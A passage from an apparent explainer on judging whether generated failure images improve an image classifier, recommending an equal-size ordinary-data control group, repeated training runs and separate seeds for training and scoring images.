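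- **A control group with the same amount of ordinary extra data.** Suppose that 1,000 generated failures raise accuracy from 97.0% to 97.6%, and 1,000 new ordinary images raise it to 97.5%. The generator is then responsible for 0.1 points, not 0.6. A random selection of failures, as in Berend's comparison, is a useful second control, but it can't show whether generating them was worthwhile.

The developer should train all of the networks for the same number of rounds and repeat each run several times, because retraining the same network twice can give slightly different results. The training and scoring images also have to come from different seeds, so that no scoring image is a variation of a training image.
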